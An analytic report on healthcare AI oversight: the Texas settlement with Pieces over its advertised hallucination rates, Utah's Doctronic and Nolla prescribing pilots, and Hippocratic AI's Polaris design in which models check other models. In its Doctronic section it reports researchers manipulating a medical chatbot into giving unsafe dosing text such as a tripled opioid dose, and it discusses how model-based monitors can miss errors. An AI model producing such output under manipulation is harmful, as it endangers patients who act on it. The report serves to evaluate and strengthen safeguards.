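Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. His press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), alleges that Pieces made deceptive claims about accuracy while at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. It calls the advertised metrics "likely inaccurate" and says they "may have deceived" hospitals. It doesn't give another estimate of the error rate or describe any patient harmed by an error.

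The state had investigated Pieces under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law. The act allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid none. It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state. Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements*, a law firm's newsletter, sets out the main terms, which run for five years:

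- If Pieces advertises a metric about the output of its generative AI, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor to substantiate the claim.
- Pieces must not make misleading or unsubstantiated statements about accuracy, testing, monitoring, metrics or training data.
- It must disclose financial arrangements with anyone who endorses its products.
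- It must give all current and future customers documents that explain the known or reasonably knowable risks, limitations and misuses of its products. These documents must also cover the data or models used in training, the intended purpose, and what users need in order to watch for inaccurate output.

Either option in the first term leaves a gap. With disclosure, a hospital learns what "severe" means, but no outsider has to check the result. An audit provides that check, but the hospital may still not learn the definition. A hospital would want both and can ask for them. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* that buyers use the settlement's terms as questions for any vendor of generative AI.

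No court decided whether the claimed error rate was true. The parties petitioned a district court in late August 2024 to approve the assurance, according to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, but the state never sued Pieces or had to prove its allegations at trial. Some coverage made this unclear. Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, had to correct a headline that called the investigation a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) refers to a "complaint" and says the accuracy claims led four hospitals to hand over patient data, a causal claim that Paxton's release doesn't make.

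Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its hallucination rate was accurate. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal, quoted in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the assurance. Pieces said the assurance dealt only with the reporting of hallucination rates and made "no mention of the safety of Pieces products". It also said that the industry had no shared system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, so Pieces had spent years developing its own.

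The company has a point that the press release infers a danger to the public from a disputed statistic without giving evidence of harm. But the terms require Pieces to disclose risks to patients, including physical injury from inaccurate output, so the assurance does seem to concern safety. Because buyers have no shared classification to rely on, vendors have reason to publish their own definition next to the number. Pieces says it gave investigators an interview, "extensive" documentation and its calculations. The attorney general's office didn't answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated, so outsiders can't tell whether the state found an arithmetic mistake, a weak method or something worse.

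### How many summaries someone would have to check

The number of checked summaries needed to support the claim is fairly easy to work out. Suppose reviewers check n independent summaries and find no severe hallucination. If the true rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one severe error more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives

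p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, n has to be about 300,000.

Reviewing 3,000 summaries and finding no errors would be enough to support Pieces' 2023 claim of an error rate below 0.1%, and a small company could manage that many reviews. Supporting Amarasingham's target of one error in a million would require 3 million reviews with no errors, more than half of all the summaries Pieces had written by September 2024.

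A later study of a different tool shows how little a small sample can establish about rare harms. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) summarises a trial published in JAMA Network Open in which doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written hospital summaries. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm or death. This is a good result, but finding no severe cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, which is 3,000 times the limit Pieces advertised.

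The requirement of 300,000 assumes that reviewers find no severe errors and wouldn't have missed any. Relaxing either assumption raises it.

| Result of the review | Summaries needed to support "below 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|
| No severe errors, and reviewers catch every one | 300,000 |
| One severe error found | 474,000 |
| Two severe errors found | 630,000 |
| None found, but the AI flags only 80% of severe errors and physicians recognise 90% of those | 417,000 |
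| None found, but reviewers catch only half | 600,000 |

Pieces produced around 340,000 summaries a month between August 2023 and September 2024, so it had enough to draw on, but reviewing them is slow. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the hallucinations in one AI summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At that speed, 300,000 reviews would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for about 230 people. Looking only for severe errors should be much faster, but even at five minutes per summary, the reviews would take 25,000 hours.

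This explains why a company would have an AI filter check summaries first. But in the process Pieces described, physicians see only what the filter flags, so they can't discover what it missed. They could read a random sample of the unflagged summaries, but they would again have to read about 300,000 to show by sampling alone that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contain a severe error. It takes less reading to plant known errors in test summaries and count how many the filter catches. If it catches 160 out of 200, its sensitivity is about 80%, and the company can correct its estimate accordingly. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

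### What counts as severe

The definition of "severe" can change the error rate more than the choice of reviewers can. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a 290-bed hospital in Japan, reports 19 hallucinations in AI-drafted summaries. Ten were major, meaning that they affected diagnosis or management. Six of the 19 were fabrications, and five of those were major. The error count is therefore 19, 10 or 5, depending on whether it includes all hallucinations, only major ones or only major fabrications, and a stricter category, such as errors likely to kill, might contain none.

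An error rate also depends on whether it is counted per sentence or per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and considered 44% of these significant for diagnosis or management, or about 0.65% of all sentences. If each note had 20 sentences, that would be roughly one significant hallucination for every eight notes. The study pooled 18 experimental set-ups, and a finished product should do better, but getting from one in eight notes to one in 100,000 would take a roughly 13,000-fold reduction. Some of that could come from better software and some from a narrower definition of an error, and the advertised rate doesn't show how much came from each.

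Amarasingham spoke of errors per summary, but "1 per 100,000" alone could also mean one error per 100,000 sentences or facts. If it meant sentences, the chance of an error in a 20-sentence summary could be as high as about 1 in 5,000.

A hallucination rate also does not count omissions. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy may contain no false sentence. Asgari and colleagues found that omissions, at 3.45%, were more than twice as common as hallucinations, and epocrates names missing details as the main concern in the JAMA Network Open trial. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI medical advice were also omissions.

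Shared definitions have begun to appear since the settlement. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) assesses AI-written clinical summaries with an adapted form of failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways something can fail and grading each one. Raters who used it agreed well on severity. *Toward Hallucination-Free AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, from Abridge, a vendor of note-writing software, grades how well the context supports a claim separately from how severe an unsupported claim would be. A hospital can't compare two vendors' error rates if the vendors use different scales.

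### Which summaries and which patients

An average error rate can hide a group of patients who face a much higher risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of summaries cover complicated stays, such as those in intensive care, and that 1 in 10,000 of these summaries contains a severe error, compared with 1 in 200,000 of the rest. The overall rate is just under 1 in 100,000, so the advertised claim is true, but patients with complicated stays face 20 times the risk of the others. A sample that left out those stays would show about half the true error rate.

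The 3/n rule also applies only to independent cases, and summaries of the same patient aren't independent. Pieces' 2023 figures imply about 14 summaries per patient. If the software wrongly writes on Monday that someone has had a stroke, it may repeat this on Tuesday, and a correct summary on Monday makes a correct one on Tuesday more likely. In the worst case, errors persist throughout a patient's stay, so 300,000 clean summaries from about 21,600 patients count as only 21,600 cases and support an upper limit on the error rate of about 1 in 7,200. Reviewers can avoid this by taking one summary per patient. They should also take all the summaries from one version of the software, which becomes harder the longer the review lasts.

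By September 2024, Pieces had reported more than 5.4 million summaries. Up to 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination at the advertised limit, and up to 5,400 at the 2023 limit. If Pieces had measured a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 with a process that misses half of the severe errors, the real number would be 108. Not all of these errors would hurt someone, because clinicians can notice a mistake before acting on it, though automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

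Pieces Technologies cited studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. Even 5,400 might compare well with that, but the comparison makes the software look better than it should, because the 10% refers to whole records, which are much longer than summaries. A hallucination rate also includes only the errors that the AI adds, not those that a faithful summary repeats from the record.

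### What consumer-protection law can reach

Laws against deceptive trade practices can cover false statements of fact, and "below 1 in 100,000" is false if the true rate is higher. They can also cover statements that the company had no good reason to believe. US advertising law expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a vendor that had checked only 5,000 summaries could be violating the law even if its number later turned out to be right.

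Vague praise carries much less legal risk for a vendor than a specific claim. If no reasonable buyer would take a boast as fact, American courts generally treat it as "puffery", which isn't legally deceptive. "Safe by design" may be puffery, depending on the context and on what else the vendor told the buyer. This gives vendors a bad incentive to avoid claims that can be checked. Pieces got into trouble over a number that someone could in principle check, but the attorney general would have had little to investigate if a competitor had promised only "the highest standards of safety".

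The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a similar case in November 2024 against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv had overstated how well its scanners detect weapons while ignoring harmless items, and cited a school where a student got a seven-inch knife past the scanner and stabbed another student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars unsupported claims about the scanners and gave some school customers, but not hospitals, the right to cancel their contracts. Pieces' customers got better documents but no right to cancel. A false sentence in a summary can go unnoticed for good, whereas a missed knife may be found later, so a regulator checking summaries has to rely much more on the vendor's own records.

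Texas has kept using its deceptive-practices act against technology companies. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes suits over surveillance by Hisense televisions and what TikTok shows to minors. Closer to healthcare, Paxton opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. That investigation concerns what the chatbots are for, so it may not clarify how a vendor should support an error rate.

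The settlement doesn't seem to have damaged Pieces' business much. MetroHealth (2025), a health system in Ohio, chose its software in April 2025. In September 2025, Smarter Technologies bought Pieces and launched SmarterNotes, which is built on Pieces' software. By then, that software had produced more than 10 million documents. The launch release gives figures for time saved and revenue gained but no hallucination rate. Smarter Technologies instead promises to capture all the meaningful data in the patient's record, "ensuring every note is accurate". Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than 1 in 100,000, but a court might well treat it as a boast.

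## Doctronic: prescribing limits outside the chatbot

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a telehealth clinic and a free public chatbot that answers medical questions. In January 2026 it began a pilot in Utah in which an AI renews prescriptions. Unlike Pieces' software, which writes text that a clinician can use or ignore, Doctronic's pilot system can send a prescription to a pharmacy. The plan is for it to eventually do so without a doctor's prior approval.

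Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of such rules for one company while it collects data. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic wrote the safety plan, and the agreement makes it binding. A renewal has five steps:

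1. The patient opens an account, and an outside company verifies their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
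5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case, which means passing it to a Doctronic physician.

The pilot covers about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug the law restricts because people may abuse it, such as an opioid). It must escalate complex cases and conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

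Physicians review less as the pilot goes on. In Phase One, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every decision, but only afterwards. In Phase Three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) instead reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be much stricter. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the Phase Two review as a 10% sample of renewals.

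The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. Utah did set them for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI more than 98% of the time on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

### Unsafe text and unsafe action

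Soon after the launch, the security company Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to produce unsafe medical text, including a tripled dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*.

Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that the Utah system is "structurally different from what was tested". He says it takes drugs from the patient's records, can renew only existing prescriptions, checks doses against outside clinical databases, and refers odd behaviour to a physician. He also says that the chatbot's text doesn't authorise a prescription, and that it is "absolutely impossible" for the chatbot to make the rest of the software change a prescription or prescribe a drug that isn't on the list.

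This reply rests on a sound distinction between unsafe text, which could hurt someone who believes it, and unsafe action, which is a harmful step the system itself takes, such as sending the wrong order to a pharmacy. A language model produces only text, so the system takes no action until other software carries one out. The risk of unsafe action therefore depends on what that software accepts.

In one invented design, the model fills in a form with a drug, a dose and instructions, and the software sends the form to the pharmacy. If the model triples the dose, the patient gets a tripled prescription unless a later check catches it. In a second invented design, the model can only request a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal of an existing prescription. The software copies the drug and dose from the record and refuses any drug that isn't on the list. Because the model has nowhere to write a dose, even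 an attacker who completely controlled the model couldn't triple the dose.

Pavelle's description sounds like the second design, but the agreement doesn't confirm it. The agreement forbids Doctronic to use the AI for drugs that aren't on the list, but a legal duty doesn't technically prevent that use. It also describes a "multi-agent AI system" that verifies, assesses and decides, without specifying which limits fixed code enforces. Doctronic has a "guardian" AI that monitors conversations for danger, but a hard limit shouldn't depend on a second model detecting a problem.

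Even in the second design, the conversation affects what the system does, because the AI decides whether to renew partly from the patient's answers. If a patient on a blood thinner mentions black stools and the AI doesn't recognise them as a sign of internal bleeding, it could renew the right drug at the right dose for someone who needs to see a doctor that day. The claim that the system can't act on what the chatbot says may be true of the drug and the dose, but not of the decision to renew.

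And no check on prescriptions stops a patient from following bad advice about tablets they already have at home.

### What the limits assume

Doctronic answers the first of the four questions well by claiming to rule out new drugs, changed doses, drugs that aren't on the list and controlled substances. It answers the second in outline by naming the record, the list and the outside databases, but an outsider can't tell how the software connects them.

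The third question, about assumptions, is harder for the company to answer, because a system that renews the prescriptions in a record depends on that record being right. In a memo on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) calls a full health record "a clinical narrative" and Surescripts "a fill record". Surescripts doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, a recent pregnancy, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. If a doctor stopped a drug at the patient's last visit, the prescription can still look active.

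The patient's regular doctor may not catch such a mistake either. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic doesn't alert primary care doctors to renewals, though it sends the data to Surescripts, where connected health records can pick it up. Sharing this data could even make an error harder to see, because if the AI renews a drug that a doctor had stopped, the renewal becomes part of the record the system checks next time.

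The claim also depends on every listed drug being safe to renew on this much information. Clinical experts reviewed the list before the launch and had several drugs removed. According to the memo, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposes requiring laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Because flecainide was on the list, a rule that admits only listed drugs would not have blocked it.

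The office replies that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Doctors who cover for colleagues approve refills from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without contacting the prescriber. The comparison is fair for a single short refill, but the office concedes in its memo that a patient's history matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

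### Which version did the testers test?

The fourth question is who checked the claim and on which version. Mindgard tested the public chatbot, not the system that serves Utah patients. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that the company couldn't "prove or disprove" that another instance of the chatbot existed. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a separate Doctronic website for the refill program, though two websites can use the same model.

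A test result applies to another version only to the extent that both versions share the parts that produced it. If the Utah system uses the same language model with similar instructions, it can probably produce the same unsafe text. The test is weak evidence about the software that sends prescriptions, which Mindgard may never have reached. Mindgard's findings about the text and Pavelle's claims about the prescriptions could therefore both be correct.

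The same rule applies to results that favour the company. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. It covers diagnosing and treating new complaints, so it is weak evidence about renewing drugs for chronic disease, especially since Pavelle says the renewal system is built differently from the public one.

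The pilot system can change too. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that physicians have judged some of its escalations too cautious. This may be sensible, but the earlier results wouldn't fully apply to a tuned system, because it could approve requests that the earlier version would have escalated. The agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't require Doctronic to repeat a phase after an update. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which vendors change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

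Four things would settle most of the dispute:

- **Access to the deployed version.** Testers need the system that Utah patients use, or an identical copy with no connection to pharmacies. They also need to know the versions of the model, its instructions and the drug list.
- **The list of permitted calls.** A call is a request from one piece of software to another. The list would show whether the model can write a dose at all, or only point to an existing prescription.
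- **Logs.** The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point. An auditor could compare each prescription sent with the record behind it, and the drug, strength and directions should match every time. A computer can do this for all renewals, so nobody needs to rely on a sample.
- **Tests of the prescribing interface.** Testers would skip the conversation and send forbidden requests directly, such as a drug that isn't on the list, a changed dose or another patient's prescription. The software should refuse them all.

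The interface tests matter most because they check the software as if the model had already failed. If the software still refuses every forbidden request, how easily someone can fool the chatbot matters much less for prescriptions.

### The note that a physician reads

False text could still lead a physician to write a bad prescription. Physicians decide every case in Phase One and will still decide the escalated cases in later phases. Axios reports that a malicious user could influence the medical summaries the system generates. A physician who trusts a false summary can change a dose or start a new drug, which the software can't do.

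Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic's programs exclude controlled substances "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note". If so, a false note can't lead to an OxyContin prescription, but it could still prompt a physician to raise the dose of a blood-pressure drug.

Fraud is probably the smaller worry. Patients can lie to a human doctor too, and Pavelle doubts there is "a large black market for statins", which lower cholesterol. Honest mistakes seem more likely. For example, a patient may say they get dizzy when they stand up, but the AI may leave this out of its summary, so the physician has no reason to ask about it. Automation bias also makes the physician less likely to check the conversation. Doctronic could reduce the risk by showing physicians the patient's own words and the Surescripts record next to the summary, and by marking which text the model wrote.

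### Utah's data and the medical board's objection

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received two monthly reports from Doctronic, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It had also reviewed Mindgard's report and concluded that the guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That conclusion is more modest than Pavelle's "absolutely impossible", partly because it covers only typical users.

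In May the state published results for the first five months. It reported them as percentages, which work out roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and a second found the renewal appropriate | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician found it appropriate | 2 |
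| AI escalated the case, and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated the case, and the physician found this too cautious | 9 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and including the second physician's reviews raises the figure to 97%. But the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The state attributes the gap to ordinary disagreement between doctors. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other.

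The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about a symptom, both could wrongly approve the renewal. The reviewers work for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation and asked a third party to validate the data. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in a letter to the medical board's chair that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. But Doctronic rated the risk in its analyses of the disputed cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate", and the AI tends to escalate too often, which is safer than escalating too rarely.

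The strongest opposition came from the state's medical board, which called for the program's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April 2026 (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that people who keep refilling without this may stay on outdated treatment for years. The board was therefore objecting to renewals that Doctronic's limits allow, and its concern would apply even if the AI never changed a dose.

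The state refused to suspend the pilot the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the AI had to assess each patient and escalate difficult cases, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. Their main reason for refusing was that a physician was reviewing every refill in Phase One. This is a good reason during Phase One, but it doesn't apply to the next phase, when prescriptions go out before a physician sees them. The officials promised that Doctronic would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety", but there is no pass mark, so they will decide what counts.

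The board's objections led to changes. In its May memo, the office cited concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards and recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records or have a free telehealth visit. It also proposed screening questions about bleeding before each blood thinner renewal. The slides for the board list the removal of one drug, better access to records and clearer liability terms.

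Doctronic's posted terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase One, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the state had set up a working group with the board. Doctronic had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to fully automate refills soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among Utah's pilots on 9 October 2026. The agreement ran for 12 months from late October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year.

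### Nolla's acne pilot and the first 100 patients

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 5 October 2026 that the state had since approved an AI from another company, Nolla Health, that writes first prescriptions for acne. Nolla can't use Doctronic's main limit because there is no earlier prescription to copy, so it relies on a short list of treatments instead. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports the company's claim that the system can't improvise treatments and can only select from preapproved treatment pathways, using photographs of the face and structured clinical data. The pilot covers adults and treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne and oral drugs.

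A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Suppose the first 100 patients produce no serious error. By the 3/n rule from the Pieces case, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious error would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90%, so the first stage would probably miss a problem of that size. The table shows the same calculations for both pilots. They assume that each patient is an independent case, that physicians notice every serious error, and that the 500 patients in Nolla's second stage are all new.

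| Patients reviewed without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage: 100 | 3% | 90% |
| Nolla, first two stages: 600 | 0.5% | 55% |
| Doctronic, Phase One: 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| Doctronic, first two phases: 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. Most of those disagreements would probably be harmless, since an acne cream that isn't the best choice rarely injures anyone. That is a good reason to begin with acne, and it makes a 3% bound easier to accept than for blood thinners.

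These bounds concern the AI's judgement, such as whether it mistakes another skin disease for acne. Testing whether the software can prescribe something that isn't on the menu doesn't require 100 patients. A tester can request it directly, as with Doctronic, and repeat the test after every update. The patients are needed to find errors that a menu can't prevent. Some of these, such as a bad reaction to a cream, may appear only weeks after a physician has approved the prescription.

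## Polaris: language models that check other language models

Doctronic uses a second AI to monitor its conversations but also limits what its software can prescribe. Hippocratic AI depends much more on models checking other models. The company sells AI that talks with patients by phone, for example to go over their medicines after a hospital stay or prepare them for a colonoscopy. In its system, Polaris, one language model talks to the patient, and a group of specialist models supports and checks it. The company calls this arrangement a "constellation."

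The company has good reason to want checks that run during the call. Spoken advice can't wait for a nurse to approve it, and no set of fixed rules covers everything a patient might ask. In *Polaris*, the company's first technical paper on the system, Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) argue that the constellation makes the system safer through redundancy. If the main model fails "for any reason", they write, the specialist keeps the system working correctly and safely. This is a strong claim, because whatever made the main model fail could make the specialist fail too.

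### One turn of a call

In the 2024 design, a single turn works roughly like this:

1. Speech recognition software turns the patient's words into text.
2. Ordinary code sends the specialists prompts based on the conversation so far. They cover medication, laboratory results and vital signs, nutrition, hospital policies, privacy, and when to bring in a human, among other things.
3. The specialists return their findings in a fixed format.
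4. The code turns the findings into short instructions and adds them to the main model's prompt.
5. The main model writes a reply, and speech software reads it to the patient.

In one example, a patient sometimes takes an extra tablet of digoxin, a heart drug, when unsure whether they took the first. The medication specialist consists of two models, a detector that picks out the drug's name and an evaluator that compares the patient's dose with the health record. The evaluator finds the dose too high, so the main model is instructed to explain the correct one. When another patient reports taking 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day, the specialist has the call transferred to a nurse.

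In both examples, the specialist checks what the patient said, not what the main model is about to say. Mukherjee and colleagues write that specialists also double-check the main model's information. But the reply is the last step in their published algorithm, so a specialist would first see a bad reply on the next turn. Some specialists also work in the background to avoid long pauses, and their findings can arrive a turn late. A late correction is often good enough, but it can't help if the patient has already hung up. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by Polaris 4, the system could pause and verify before sensitive actions.

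The specialist that tracks the call's checklist removes finished tasks from the main model's prompt, adds the next ones, and decides when to end the call. The main model decides when to move on from a topic, and the specialist only records that decision. The designers chose this because the call might get stuck if the specialist could keep a topic open when the main model tried to move on. As a result, the specialist can't stop the main model from skipping a question.

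The privacy check comes closest to a guarantee. Until the person on the phone has given the right name and either a date of birth or a record number, the main model's prompt contains no health records. It can't reveal what it doesn't have, however cleverly someone questions it. (An impostor who knows the patient's name and birthday would still get through.)

In a June 2026 recruitment release, Hippocratic AI wrote that the specialists check the main model "deterministically, on every clinical claim". In the 2024 design, the code that passes the messages is deterministic, but the specialists are language models, and they don't all run on every turn. Even a language model set up to give the same answer to the same input can give the same wrong answer every time.

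### The company's tests with clinicians

In the 2024 evaluation, more than 1,100 US nurses and 130 physicians played patients on calls with Polaris and then filled in a survey. The results cover about 3,475 conversations. Sixty of the nurses, chosen at random, also had calls with human nurses. The nurses reported nothing incorrect in 96.94% of the Polaris calls and 81.16% of the calls with human nurses. They thought the advice could cause severe harm in 0.04% of the Polaris calls and in none of the others.

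The same paper compares Polaris with GPT-4, then a leading general model, on specific tasks. Polaris handled 82% of the cases about overdoses of non-prescription drugs correctly, against 38% for GPT-4, but it still got 18% wrong even with its specialists. GPT-4 did slightly better at checking whether patients took their prescriptions as directed, with 97% against 94%. These results don't isolate the effect of the checkers, because GPT-4 also differs from Polaris's main model in many ways.

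Bhimani (2025), Hippocratic AI's chief medical officer, reports a later and much larger test in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. It covered four versions of the system and included 307,038 calls by 6,234 US clinicians. The clinician on the call flagged anything that seemed wrong, the company's own nurses reviewed the flags, and physicians settled the difficult ones. Reviewers counted incorrect advice as an error and graded it by the harm it could cause. The company's 2026 paper gives some different figures.

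| Version | Correct advice, 2025 report | Correct advice, 2026 paper | Risk of severe harm, 2025 report | Risk of severe harm, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 93.23% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 98.75% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 99.38% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 4.0 | | 99.90% | | 0.00% |

The company may have reclassified some of the early calls. The 2026 paper also gives two different rates for the final version in the large test, 99.38% and 99.58%. The overall trend is still a large improvement, but the 2025 figures show the risk of severe harm rising between the first two versions, while the 2026 figures show it falling by two thirds.

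The review process could remove errors from the count but couldn't add any that the clinician on the call had missed. Clinicians should be good at noticing wrong statements but may be worse at noticing omissions, such as the AI never asking about chest pain. Unlike many patients, they also know how to pronounce drug names.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The 2026 paper gives "Human Clinicians" a score of 81.16%, with 14.72% harmless errors and 4.12% that risked minor harm. These figures are identical to those from 2024, so the human score still seems to come from role-played calls that 60 nurses rated. Mukherjee and colleagues say the Polaris 4.0 result covers all connected calls, whereas the human nurses spoke to colleagues playing patients.

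The current version is Polaris 6. *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) describes a main model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 30 supervisor models and 142 monitors. The whole system has 7.4 trillion parameters, up from about one trillion in 2024. Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reports the same 99.90% rate of correct advice for Polaris 6.0 as for Polaris 4.0. It also claims "Zero" incidents of harm in more than 323 million patient interactions, but doesn't define an incident. A patient harmed by taking the wrong dose after a call may never connect the harm to the call, so the company might not hear about it.

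That page also cites more than 775,000 test calls across all versions of Polaris. The total was about 725,000 when the company was promoting Polaris 5.0, so only about 50,000 calls have been added since then.

Hippocratic AI ran all of these tests itself. The clinicians who made the calls provided some outside judgement, but the company's nurses decided which of their complaints were valid. The "External Validation" section of the 2026 paper describes the company's own deployments with large health plans. A hospital would want results from a group that chose its own cases and could publish whatever it found.

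### Does a second check multiply safety?

Suppose the main model errs in 1 case in 100 and the checker misses 1 error in 10. It's tempting to multiply these and conclude that 1 case in 1,000 gets through. The correct formula is

P(error gets through) = P(main model errs) × P(checker misses it, given that the main model erred).

The second factor is the checker's miss rate on the errors that this main model makes. It equals 1 in 10 only if the checker's misses are unrelated to what caused the error. If the checker misses 6 in 10 of the main model's errors, 6 cases in 1,000 will contain an undetected error.

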